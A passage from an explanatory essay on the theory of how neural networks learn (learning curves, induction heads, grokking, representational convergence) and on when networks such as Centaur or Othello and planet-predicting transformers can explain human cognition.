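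- *Simple empirical laws.* A model's loss falls along a predictable curve, a power law, as its size, its training data or the computing power grows. Nobody can yet calculate the exponents of these curves in advance for realistic models.
- *Settings that theorists can separate.* Engineers choose settings such as the step size, which they call hyperparameters. Theorists have worked out how the step size should change with a network's width, so engineers can tune it on a small model and reuse it on a large one.
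- *Universal behaviour.* Networks with different designs and training data often end up alike in some respects.

One of the empirical laws is that when researchers train real networks on all their data at once, the sharpest curvature of the loss tends to climb to about 2 ÷ step size and hover there. In a simple bowl-shaped loss, each training step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − step size × curvature. With a step size of 0.1 and a curvature of 15, the factor is −0.5, so each step overshoots the bottom but lands closer to it. With a curvature of 25, the factor is −1.5, so each step lands further away. The boundary between the two is a curvature of 2 ÷ 0.1 = 20. Theorists can explain fairly well why the curvature stops climbing near this boundary, but not why it climbs in realistic networks.

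Simon and colleagues want the finished theory to have seven properties. It should be *fundamental*, meaning that it starts from the training procedure, and *mathematical*. It should be *predictive*, with claims that simple experiments can check, and *comprehensive*, covering training, activations and final weights together. It should also be *intuitive*, *useful* to engineers, and *humble*, meaning explicit about where it breaks down. This list emphasizes general laws much more than interpretability research usually has. Ayonrinde and Jaburi found that the field neglects lawfulness and unification, among other virtues.

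Under the proposal, mechanistic interpretability would be the biology of deep learning, finding and describing the parts of particular networks. Learning mechanics would be its physics, dealing with totals and averages over many weights. The study of a model's behaviour and personality would be its psychology. Interpretability researchers would supply phenomena for theorists to explain, and theorists would work out when common assumptions of interpretability hold, such as that features are directions or that each circuit matters for only a few inputs. Neither group could replace the other, since nobody can write down a formula that tells dogs from cats by their pixels.

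### Two weights

The simplest solvable case that shows something surprising has two weights. The network multiplies its input by w₁ and the result by w₂, so overall it multiplies the input by a = w₁ × w₂. Suppose the right answer is always s times the input, where s is the strength of a regularity in the data. For an input of 1 and a loss of ½(s − a)², gradient descent with tiny steps gives:

rate of change of w₁ = w₂ × (s − a)

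rate of change of w₂ = w₁ × (s − a)

By the product rule, a changes at the rate (w₁² + w₂²)(s − a). Weights that start equal stay equal, so w₁² and w₂² both equal a, and:

da/dt = 2a(s − a)

Learning is slow at the start because a is small, and slow at the end because the error, s − a, is small. In between it is fast, so the learning curve is S-shaped. Solving the equation gives the time at which the network has learned half of s, from a starting value a₀:

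t = ln(s/a₀ − 1) ÷ 2s

Suppose a larger network learns two such regularities side by side, both starting from a₀ = 0.01. It has half learned the one with s = 4 at about t = 0.75, and the one with s = 1 at about t = 2.3. At t = 0.75, it has learned only 4% of the weaker regularity, although both were in the data from the beginning.

This delay comes from having two layers. A network with a single weight follows db/dt = s − b and has half learned either regularity by about t = 0.7. Adding a second layer changes the order of learning because each weight's progress then depends on the size of the other, even though one weight can compute anything that two multiplied weights can.

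The equation also shows how smooth training can look abrupt. If a₀ is a hundred times smaller, the network takes until t = 4.6 to half learn the weak regularity, but going from 10% to 90% learned still takes only 2.2 units of time. Someone watching its performance would see almost no progress for a long time and then a quick rise, although the same equation applies throughout.

### Animals before birds

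*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) uses this equation to explain how children's concepts develop. Children generally learn broad distinctions before fine ones, with long periods of little change and sudden reorganisations. The paper's network has two layers of weights and no cut-off, and learns which properties things have, such as that a canary can fly.

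Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, splits the links between things and properties into separate dimensions, each with its own strength s. If the starting weights are small and the inputs for different things are uncorrelated, the network learns each dimension separately, according to the equation above. For a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, one dimension covers what all four share, another separates animals from plants, and weaker ones separate the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose. The animal–plant dimension accounts for more of the data than the weaker ones, so the network learns it earlier. Simulations of an older, more realistic network with cut-offs had shown the same order.

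The theory also explains a peculiar kind of mistake. Suppose that only the canary can fly, and that the network learns one dimension at a time. Its predictions for "can fly" (1 is yes and 0 is no) are then:

| What the network has learned so far | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What all four share | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Animals versus plants | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Canary versus salmon | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

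For a while during training, the network partly predicts that salmon can fly, although this wasn't in any of its training examples. It has learned that salmon are animals and that half the animals in its training data can fly, but not yet how the animals that fly differ from those that don't. Children also sometimes hold false beliefs that they can't have learned from experience, such as that worms have bones. Saxe and colleagues proved that a network with one layer of weights never makes this kind of mistake, because all its predictions move steadily towards the right values.

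They also calculated when a network can learn a category at all. For separate categories hidden in random noise, this depends on a single number:

coherence = signal-to-noise ratio × (things in the category × properties in the category) ÷ √(all things × all properties)

The network learns nothing about a category whose coherence is 1 or less. With 1,000 things, 1,600 properties and a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, a category of 40 things that share 40 properties has a coherence of about 1.26, so the network can learn it. A category of 30 things that share 30 properties has a coherence of about 0.71, which is too low for the network to learn.

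The theory is less convincing about naming. People are quickest to name things at a middle level, as a "bird" rather than an "animal" or a "robin", but in the theory, a network learning a simple family tree of concepts always learns the broadest category first. Saxe and colleagues can get the middle level to come first by assuming that categories at that level are especially unlike one another. This is plausible, but because the theory can fit either order, testing it requires an independent measurement of how similar the categories are. They also point out that the naming studies mostly involve older people than the studies of early concepts, so the two findings may not conflict.

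Researchers have since applied the idea to language models. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) traces the hierarchical arrangement of concepts inside these models to the way words occur together in text. Showing that such a network can explain anything about children would also require evidence from children.

### A sudden gain in learning from context

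Induction heads are a well-studied case of a mechanism forming in language models. They let a model that has seen "Marie Curie" once continue a later "Marie" with "Curie". They also work on random tokens, so researchers can detect them by showing a model the same random sequence twice.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) analysed 34 transformers over the course of training. In-context learning is the improvement a model gets from text in its input, without any change to its weights. The paper measured it by comparing a model's loss at the 500th token of a text with its loss at the 50th. Early in training, the loss was less than 0.15 lower at the 500th token. This difference rose to about 0.4 between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times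 as much probability late in the text as near the start.

Induction heads formed in the same window of training in every model with more than one layer. One-layer models never formed them and never gained much in-context learning. The models' mistakes also changed as one would expect if induction heads were forming. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, they became better at completing "Dursleys" after its first appearance, but worse at predicting "Potter" in "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had earlier been followed by "Dursley". A general improvement in the models would not explain the worse prediction.

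The timing could still have had another cause, such as the models learning to combine their layers in general, which would help many mechanisms at once. To test this, the researchers let every head mix the previous token's key into the current one. An induction head normally needs two layers, because each token's key has to carry information about the token before it, but with this change even a one-layer model could form one. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than before. In small models without feed-forward layers, removing the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning.

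For large models, Olsson and colleagues had mainly correlational evidence, sometimes from only 15 points in training, and they called it preliminary. Their broadest claim, that induction heads account for most in-context learning in models of every size, now looks doubtful for learning a task from a few examples. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) cite work by Yin and Steinhardt, who attribute this ability to a different set of heads.

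Later research explains more about why and when induction heads form. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, held parts of a network's activations fixed throughout training and identified three smaller circuits whose interaction produces the sudden change. Aoyama and colleagues found a formula for its timing:

training tokens needed ≈ 574,000 × (batch size)^0.63 × (context size)^0.38

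The batch size is the number of texts the network processes before each weight update, and the context size is the length of each text in tokens. With texts of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 46 million tokens for batches of 16 and about 407 million for batches of 512. The larger batches need fewer updates, about 780 instead of 2,800, but each update uses 32 times as much text. Model size made no significant difference over the range from 50 million to 7 billion weights.

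The predicted and observed numbers of tokens had a correlation of 0.986. This somewhat overstates the formula's accuracy, because both numbers are the number of updates multiplied by the tokens per update, so they would correlate even if the formula predicted the number of updates badly. But it is impressive that a formula with so few quantities works across models of such different sizes.

The training text also has to contain enough repetition for induction heads to form. Aoyama and colleagues found none in models trained on contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, or on text in which only 30% of passages contained a repeated pair of tokens. In artificial data, whether the heads formed depended mainly on how often pairs recurred and how reliably the first token predicted the second. A reasonable explanation is that language models form induction heads because people repeat names and phrases, and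 copying them lowers the loss.

### A clock with 113 hours

Modular addition is addition on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small one-layer transformers to add on a clock with 113 hours. They trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The networks soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, their accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed success *grokking*.

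The main network adds angles, much as GPT-J does. It places each number n on several circles, at an angle of 360° × k × n ÷ 113, where k is different for each circle. Attention and the feed-forward part then combine the sines and cosines of the two angles, x and y:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The output weights compare the summed angle with the angle of every possible answer. Each circle contributes the cosine of the difference, which is 1 for the right answer.

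One circle isn't enough to separate the right answer clearly from every wrong one. The network used five, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On the k = 14 circle, an answer that is off by 8 is 112/113 of a full turn from the right one, so its cosine is 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer, and the two are hard to tell apart. On the k = 35 circle, the same wrong answer has a cosine of −0.99. Adding the cosines from all five circles with equal weight gives 5 for the right answer and about 1.4 for the wrong one.

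Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by deleting frequencies from the network. Deleting the five that it used reduced its performance to chance, while deleting the other 95% slightly improved it. Since they knew the mechanism, they could also measure how it developed during training, and they found three phases:

1. *Memorisation*: the network stores the answers to the training pairs.
2. *Circuit formation*: the circles and the trigonometry develop, but the memorised answers still interfere on new pairs.
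3. *Cleanup*: weight decay, a part of training that keeps shrinking the weights, removes the memorised answers.

Training builds the general mechanism gradually, over a long time. Accuracy jumps during cleanup, when the mechanism is already in place, so the improvement looks sudden from outside.

Weight decay also partly explains the mechanism. The networks did not grok without weight decay or a similar pressure, and *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) describes training as a competition between a circuit that memorises and one that generalises. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) comes closer to a theory, using a network so simple that its author could calculate suitable weights by hand. It also reports that infinitely wide networks in the lazy regime don't grok modular addition, which makes sense if they can't learn the circles. These are tiny networks, trained for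 thousands of passes on a task with exact answers, so language models may not learn most things this way.

### Leftovers

Weight decay removed the memorised answers in Nanda's networks, but training may not always remove what is no longer useful. Saphra argues that some structures in finished networks are *vestigial*, meaning that they developed early in training and no longer matter, like the remains of hind legs in whales.

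Her main example comes from networks that classify images. Many of their neurons respond strongly to a single class, such as cats, and a researcher who looked only at the finished network might conclude that the network needs them. But when researchers prevented such neurons from developing during training, the networks performed better. This is good evidence that the neurons weren't necessary. It also matters for the search for readable neurons, because a neuron can have one clear meaning without helping the network much.

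According to Saphra, ablating the neurons after training wouldn't settle whether the network needed to develop them. Other parts of the network may have come to depend on a neuron, so switching it off can do damage even if the network would have managed well without ever having it. To call a structure vestigial in the strict sense, researchers would also have to show that it was once useful.

Cammarata's theory of recursive generalisation is also about how a model develops during training. He proposes an order in which his "do it yourself" neuron gained its meanings, and someone could check that order with enough copies of the model saved at different points in training. Saphra says that companies rarely release such copies, and that researchers are even less often able to compare several training runs of a large model.

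Those comparisons matter because small accidents early in training can change a network in ways that later training never reverses. Saphra also uses this variation to look for connections between structure and behaviour. If a structure and a behaviour vary together across many runs that differ only in their random starting weights, the two are probably connected, which nobody could conclude from one finished model.

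### Do separately trained networks converge?

Simon and colleagues collect evidence that different networks learn some of the same mechanisms, which would mean that interpretability doesn't have to start again with each new model. Image generators with quite different architectures produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. Networks trained from different random weights, and even on different tasks, often have similar activations. As language models improve, their activations become more like those of models trained on images.

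Neuron 12 in one network doesn't necessarily correspond to neuron 12 in another, so researchers can compare networks by which inputs each treats as similar. For example, they can find the ten nearest neighbours of "dog" in each network's activations, count how many appear in both lists, and repeat this for thousands of words. They can also compare the distances between all the inputs at once, or connect the first half of one network to the second half of another and test whether the combined network still works.

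A 2026 paper by Gröger and colleagues found that the apparent convergence between models' representations depends crucially on how it is measured. Simon and colleagues, who cite this paper, conclude that nobody yet knows how far convergence extends, and list the question among the theory's open problems. So there is good evidence for some convergence, but not for the strong claim that all good models approach one universal representation.

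Similar representations also don't guarantee similar mechanisms. Llama arranges the months in a circle but doesn't use the circle to add, and another model with the same circle could. Modular addition is a better test for comparing mechanisms, because researchers understand the networks that perform it in detail. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes the finding by Zhong and colleagues that transformers learn this task with one of two algorithms. The "clock" algorithm adds the two angles, as in Nanda's network. The "pizza" algorithm also starts from circles, but uses the midpoint between the two numbers' positions. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) reports that one network can contain several algorithms in parallel.

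*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), however, argues that the different solutions share a single abstract algorithm. Both views can be right at different levels of description. The clock and pizza algorithms both turn numbers into angles and pick the answer that is consistent across several circles, but they combine the angles differently. Anyone asking whether two networks "do the same thing" has to specify how much detail counts, and this matters even more when comparing networks with brains.

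Simon and colleagues suspect that networks become alike mainly because their training data have the same structure. That would fit the induction heads, which depend on repetition in text, and the circles, which suit any task with a repeating cycle. It would also limit what we can conclude from convergence, since networks trained on different kinds of data would be less likely to converge.

### Is a theory of training possible, and would it help?

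Researchers have looked for a theory of neural networks for decades without finding one. Simon and colleagues reply that the most interesting networks are recent, that many more people now study them, and that experiments are quick and cheap. Sciences often take decades to develop anyway. These are fair reasons to keep trying, but they would apply equally to a search that was going to fail.

Others object that theorists understand only networks far simpler than a large language model. Simon and colleagues agree that the full theory will take a long time, but say that partial theories already help with tasks such as choosing step sizes or tracing a model's output back to its training data. They answer people who care only about a model's high-level behaviour by saying that scientists will need explanations at every level, just as psychology hasn't made biology unnecessary.

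They also expect some readers to ask why people should bother developing a theory if AI systems will soon understand themselves. They answer that theory is already useful, that AI is unlikely to solve the problem without human experts, and that people will need a theory they can follow to oversee AI. The last reason is the best, because it would hold even if AI systems did most of the research.

A harder objection is that researchers need a theory of data rather than of networks. The two-weight equation partly supports this objection, because it explains why a network learns strong regularities first but not what the regularities in human language are or how strong they are. Simon and colleagues say that both theories are necessary. *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, a sympathetic essay on the forum LessWrong by someone who works in the area, finds no theory of data satisfying so far.

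*Quick paper review*, a more critical LessWrong post, argues that learning mechanics has mostly explained facts that people already knew and that its practical results are weak. The post's main exception is the method for transferring step sizes, which it says engineers could also have found by trial and error or with simple toy models. The reviewer adds that researchers using the theory don't try to find the algorithm in any particular network. A commenter replied that if explaining leading models is so hard even with such sophisticated mathematics, the important complexity probably lies in the data. The reviewer answered that a rock learns nothing from any amount of data, so the learner matters too.

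Theories of training have mostly explained results that were already known. Saxe and colleagues explained patterns that psychologists had already observed, and theorists calculated the weights for modular addition after grokking was a known puzzle. The clearest successful prediction about a mechanism came from Olsson and colleagues, who predicted before training an altered one-layer transformer that it would gain in-context learning. They made that prediction by working out which parts an induction head needs, without a general theory of training.

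## When can a mechanism in a network explain something about the human mind?

Saxe and colleagues' small network made the same kind of mistake as a child who believes that worms have bones. The strongest conclusion one could draw from this is that children learn the way the network does, but that needs far more evidence than the weaker conclusions do.

### Four conclusions from one sum

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using one path for the rough size of the answer and another for its last digit. The most cautious conclusion is that a system can add two-digit numbers without carrying the 1. This is a *proof of possibility*, which requires only a network that does the task and a check that nobody built the disputed ingredient into it. It doesn't show whether people carry the 1. Trott, in *Should psycholinguists use LLMs as "model organisms"?*, recommends using language models this way, as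 a baseline for how much anyone could learn from text alone.

The network can also be a source of hypotheses about people. Perhaps people, too, add by combining a rough size with a last digit. The network doesn't have to resemble a person for this hypothesis to be useful, because the evidence will come from people. If the correct sum is 95, someone using this method might answer 85 if their estimate of the size is below 90, or 105 if it is above 100. Someone who forgets to carry would also answer 85, but has no particular reason to answer 105. A psychologist could therefore test the hypothesis by counting how often people give each wrong answer.

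A *model organism* stands in for people in experiments that nobody can do on humans. Neuroscientists put electrodes into rats' brains to study vision, but Trott points out that no animal has anything close enough to human language. With a network, researchers could disable the last-digit path and record the mistakes, or train a copy on text that never mentions carrying. To apply the results to people, they need independent reasons to think people share the relevant mechanism, just as a drug trial in mice is useful only if the disease works similarly in humans.

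The strongest claim is that the network is a *cognitive model*, meaning that it adds the way people do. This requires the network to match people at Marr's algorithmic level. It should compute the same intermediate results, have difficulty with the same sums, make the same kinds of errors, and have the same limits, such as a small working memory.

### Ptolemy's circles

Many networks predict human behaviour or brain activity very well, and their makers sometimes treat this as a step towards a cognitive model. Serre and Pavlick (2025) argue in *From Prediction to Understanding* that prediction, however accurate, doesn't amount to explanation. Their example is Ptolemy's ancient astronomy, in which each planet moves on a small circle, an epicycle, whose centre moves on a larger circle around the Earth. The system predicted the planets' positions well, but the planets don't move that way.

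Epicycles fit so well partly because they are so flexible:

position = large circle + smaller circle + still smaller circle + …

A sum like this can approximate almost any repeating path if it has enough circles of suitable sizes and speeds, so a good fit is weak evidence that the circles exist. A perfect interchange score was weak evidence for a similar reason when Sutter and colleagues allowed arbitrarily complicated maps.

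Galileo exposed the problem when he saw through his telescope that Venus goes through a full set of phases, like the Moon, which could not happen in Ptolemy's arrangement. Better predictions of Venus's position in the sky would never have revealed it.

Pavlick made a related point about language models in 2024. Critics say that nobody designed these models as theories of the mind, and that using one to explain the brain would replace one black box with another. Pavlick replied that for language they are still the best computational model of human behaviour "by a long shot", and that researchers can study how the models work internally, though her reply only works if they actually do so.

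### Centaur

Centaur is a language model trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) collected data from 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made more than ten million choices. They rewrote every experiment as text, with the instructions, what the participant saw and which key they pressed. To make Centaur, they trained Llama 3.1 70B, a larger relative of the model that does the month arithmetic, to predict the key presses. They kept the original weights fixed and trained only a set of added weights, equal to 0.15% of the original number.

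The researchers held back a tenth of the participants and measured how much probability Centaur gave to the choices these people made. They compared Centaur with the original Llama and with specialised cognitive models, such as theories of how people learn from rewards. They also tested Centaur on experiments that were not in the training data. One changed the story of a familiar task from spaceships to magic carpets. Another had people choose among three options, whereas similar experiments in the training data had two.

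These are the typical probabilities (geometric means) that correspond to their average scores:

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| New cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three options instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | none |

Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers could compare them. Some of these wins were easier than they look. In the experiment with three options, where random guessing gives 33%, the specialised model performed close to chance. The reasoning questions came from a law school admission test, which normally offers five answers. If these questions did too, assigning each answer a 20% probability would have scored slightly better than Centaur.

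Binz and colleagues also had Centaur make its own choices, without giving it any human choices to continue from. In the *horizon task*, people choose repeatedly between two slot machines and have to decide when to explore the less familiar one. Centaur earned about as many points as people did (54.1 against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. In economic games, it predicted people's moves with 64% accuracy and an artificial player's with 35%, a difference one would want in a model of people in particular.

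### Predicting choices without the task

Critics soon found that Centaur could do well without information that people need. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) report that it outperformed specialised models even when they gave it no task, and that much of its advantage came from patterns in people's sequences of choices. On other tasks, it did worse than the specialised models when the researchers removed the earlier choices.

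Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on the four tasks where it had done best. When they deleted the instructions, Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four. When they also deleted the description of what happened, leaving only the list of keys pressed, it beat them on two. In a third version, they replaced the instructions with an instruction to output "J" every time. Centaur did not follow this instruction and again beat the specialised models on all four tasks.

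Suppose, for example, that people repeat their previous choice 80% of the time. A program that always gives a repeat an 80% probability would have an average score of −(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) ≈ 0.50, where lower is better. That would beat the specialised models' average of 0.56 across the experiments, even though the program has no information about whether the choices concerned slot machines or gardens.

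The order to output "J" is a weaker test than it seems. Centaur was meant to predict what the participant would do next, and the participant in the transcript wasn't always pressing J. A good predictor should therefore predict that this person will keep ignoring the order. Centaur also did significantly better with the original text than with any of the altered versions, so it does use information about the task.

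People do repeat their earlier choices, and a program that predicts people should use this. But many specialised models were built to explain how people use rewards or evidence, and Centaur can outscore them by being better at something else. In that case, its higher score is no reason to prefer it as an account of how people use rewards.

Namazova, Musslick and colleagues (2025) also question whether Centaur can stand in for participants. They found that the behaviour it generates differs from people's, including on the horizon task, where Binz and colleagues had reported a match. In their view, a simulator has to reproduce the effects that psychologists already know about, but it doesn't have to explain anything. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold.

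Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, add that Centaur has none of the basic limits of human cognition. According to Science (2025), critics pointed to its ability to recall far too many digits and respond with superhuman reaction times. The limit on recall is much of what a theory of memory has to explain. More generally, *Not Even Wrong* (2025) contrasts Centaur with unified theories of cognition such as Soar and ACT-R, which specify the mind's parts and how they interact, and which rule out some behaviour. Centaur proposes no cognitive mechanisms, so *Not Even Wrong* concludes that, as it stands, it offers no path to a theory.

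Similarity to brain activity isn't enough to establish the stronger claim. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's activations predicted brain scans better after it was trained on human choices, even though that training included no brain data. But *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that models not trained on the tasks also show this similarity.

Centaur has done better as a source of hypotheses. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) describes a system of AI agents called AUTOCOG, which starts with established psychological theories, designs experiments for which the theories predict different results, and revises the theory that does worse. Centaur simulated the participants in these experiments. The revised theories predicted the behaviour of real people better than the original theories did, on data the agents had not used.

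The agents could produce a good theory of Centaur instead of people, which only testing against data from real people can detect. The theories passed that test here. The paper suggests using Centaur for early rounds, while the theories still make clearly different predictions and the experiments resemble its training data, and then switching to people. Centaur's errors do less harm in this role because it only has to get the comparison between two theories right.

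### Kepler or Newton?

Nobody knows the true mechanism of the human mind, so it is hard to say whether a model that predicts people well has learned it. This is easier to check for planets, because we know the laws that govern their motion. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used Newton's laws to simulate ten million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems that were not in its training data.

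Then they trained it further to output the force on each planet. If the network had already been computing forces, it should have needed few examples, but the forces it output were poor. They also searched for the formula that best described its answers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. In five samples of solar systems, the search found five different formulas, all nonsensical. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that had received the true masses, positions and velocities.

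That comparison somewhat favors the other model. A light planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit, so the transformer had little chance of inferring that mass from positions. But it had access to the distances, and three of the five formulas don't contain distance.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the planets' positions were represented. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so neighbouring positions were unrelated symbols at the start of training. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions the network could see.

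Newton's laws need only the last two:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

For instance, suppose a planet moves on a circle of radius 1, in units where the sun's pull at that distance is also 1, and the time step is 0.2. The planet was at (0.980, −0.199) one step ago and is now at (1, 0). The pull contributes −1 × 0.2², or −0.040, to the first coordinate, so the formula gives the next position as (2 − 0.980 − 0.040, 0.199), or (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places.

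When the network was given only two positions, a linear probe could recover the force from its activations with an R² of about 0.999. When it was given 100, the R² for force fell to about 0.9, but the probe could now recover the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit with an R² of about 0.998. Liu and colleagues conclude that the first network computes forces, as Newton did, while the second fits an ellipse to the past positions and continues along it, as Kepler did. The second network also predicted the planet's motion more accurately over long periods, because noise affected it less.

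This evidence comes from probes, without interventions, and 0.9 is a high score for a quantity that a network supposedly doesn't compute. The experiment still makes it plausible that two networks trained on the same data for the same task can use different mechanisms, and that the one whose mechanism is further from the physical cause can predict better. The comparison with Ptolemy doesn't quite fit the ellipse network, since planets do follow ellipses and the network had found a true regularity that was sufficient for its task.

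### A board that nobody showed the network

Board games provide the best-known evidence on the other side. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and a move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on lists of legal Othello moves, without showing it the board. It learned to make legal moves, and nonlinear probes could recover from its activations which squares were black, white or empty, while linear probes did poorly.

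Changing the activations to represent a different board made the network predict moves that fit that board, so the network was using its representation of the board.

The linear probes had failed because they tested for the wrong thing. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the network represents each disc as "mine" or "yours", depending on whose turn it is, and that a linear probe can read this accurately. Storing the board this way is sensible because the rule for legal moves is then the same for both players. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes how simple linear changes to this representation also alter the network's moves. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the investigation with seven kinds of language model, including Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5, and found further support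 for the hypothesis. Psychologists could miss information in the same way, because a person's brain may represent it in terms that the experimenter didn't think of.

Vafa and colleagues also tested Othello networks, with less favorable results. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, and a network that has learned to represent games as boards should treat such sequences alike when it learns any new task that depends only on the board. Their transformer did so 70.3% of the time, compared with 70.8% for a transformer that had not been trained on Othello. When they trained another kind of network to reconstruct the board, it often got some discs wrong, but the board it produced still allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one.

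The interventions show that a network uses a board representation for the task it learned, but Vafa and colleagues' test shows that this training doesn't make the representation a ready basis for other tasks. The networks were trained only to produce legal moves, so nothing in the training favoured keeping details of the board that didn't affect which moves were legal. A person who knows the game, however, can tell which colour has more discs along the edge by looking at the board. The Othello network therefore proves that a system can build a useful representation of a board from moves alone, but it would be a poor model of a human player.

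### Aeroplanes and birds

A common objection to this is that aeroplanes fly but don't help us understand birds, because they have no feathers, don't flap their wings, and use engines. Engineers built language models to produce text, and there may be no more reason to expect them to explain how people talk.

Marr used bird flight to argue almost the reverse. He thought that nobody could understand flight by studying only feathers, and that you need aerodynamics first. Aeroplanes and birds both stay up because of how air flows around their wings, and both stall if they tilt their wings too steeply. An engineer with a wind tunnel can therefore explain why a bird's wing has roughly the shape it has, but not how the bird's muscles work or how it decides where to land. The useful question is which facts about birds come from the problem of flying, and which come from the particular way birds solve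 it.

In vision research, networks have helped with facts of the first kind. In 2014, Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues compared many networks with recordings from a late stage of monkeys' visual cortex, where neurons respond to complicated shapes that are hard to describe in words. Networks that recognised objects more accurately also predicted these neurons' responses better, although none was trained on brain data. This suggests that the neurons respond as they do because such responses are useful for recognising objects.

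This relationship may not continue, however. Drew Linsley, Pinyuan Feng and Serre argued in 2025 that as networks approached or passed human accuracy, their similarity to primate vision levelled off and sometimes declined. Networks also lack oddities that evolved in the eye. In a debate over networks as models of vision, Bowers and colleagues listed the large blind spot and the inverted retina, in which light passes through several layers before it reaches the receptors. A model of human vision should explain how people see so well despite these features, but a network that receives a clean photograph does not have to compensate for them.

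Serre and Pavlick give a general reason to expect such differences. Companies improve networks by adding data, weights and computing power, while brains became more capable under the constraints of evolution and growing up. Serre and Pavlick recommend building some of these constraints into networks. The planet example supports this, since just limiting the network to two past positions seems to have changed its mechanism. People have small working memories, so a language model that can reread thousands of words may solve a task in a way that no person could.

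The differences in experience are just as large. Trott estimates that children hear about ten million words in their first ten years, while GPT-3 trained on billions. Children also have to pick out words from a stream of sound, whereas a language model receives text that is already cut into tokens. Most chat assistants learn from people's ratings as well as from text, so they are poor evidence about what text alone can teach.

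Trott considers one difference between language models and people an advantage. Most language models have never touched or seen anything, so researchers can compare them with people to measure what a body adds. This works for proofs of possibility, because if a network without a body can do something, a body isn't necessary for it. It works less well for a cognitive model, because people may use their bodies even for tasks that don't require one. Trott also notes that psychologists already rely on an unrepresentative group, undergraduates at Western universities, and still learn something from studying them.

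### From capital cities to the brain

Pavlick proposes a cycle in which neuroscience and AI research each supply what the other lacks. Neuroscientists contribute hypotheses about representations, and methods such as comparing which items a system treats as similar. AI researchers test the hypotheses in networks, where they can disable parts at will or build in a mechanism from the start. The results lead to new hypotheses about the brain, and perhaps to networks that need less data. A mechanism can be useful even if it turns out that people don't use it, because ruling it out takes an experiment that researchers might not otherwise have thought of.

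Serre and Pavlick give one hypothesis that is ready for testing. In a language model, adding one vector to the activations for "good" can produce its opposite, "bad", and adding another can produce the Spanish "bueno". Merullo and colleagues' capital-city vector turned China into Beijing in the same way. If human concepts have a similar organisation, then researchers should be able to find semantic relations in brain activity by adding and subtracting:

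pattern for "Paris" − pattern for "France" + pattern for "Italy" ≈ pattern for "Rome"

Here a pattern is a list of measurements taken while someone reads the word, with one measurement for each small region in a brain scan or each electrode.

"Rome" and "Italy" are related, so their patterns may already be similar. A fair test therefore requires the sum to be closer to "Rome" than the pattern for "Italy" is alone, and closer to "Rome" than to "Madrid". Noise also matters more here than in a direct comparison of two words. If every pattern has independent noise with variance σ², the difference between the two sides of the formula has variance 4σ², rather than 2σ² for the direct comparison. A failure with a handful of words would therefore mean little, and researchers would need to average over many pairs.

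Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Analogy-Related Information Can Be Accessed by Simple Addition and Subtraction*, had already done something very similar. They scanned people who were reading single words, not solving analogies, and found that adding and subtracting the patterns of brain activity gave information about the relation between two words. Patterns from a region in the left parietal lobe alone may have been enough. They reasonably call the evidence initial, but it is what the hypothesis predicts.

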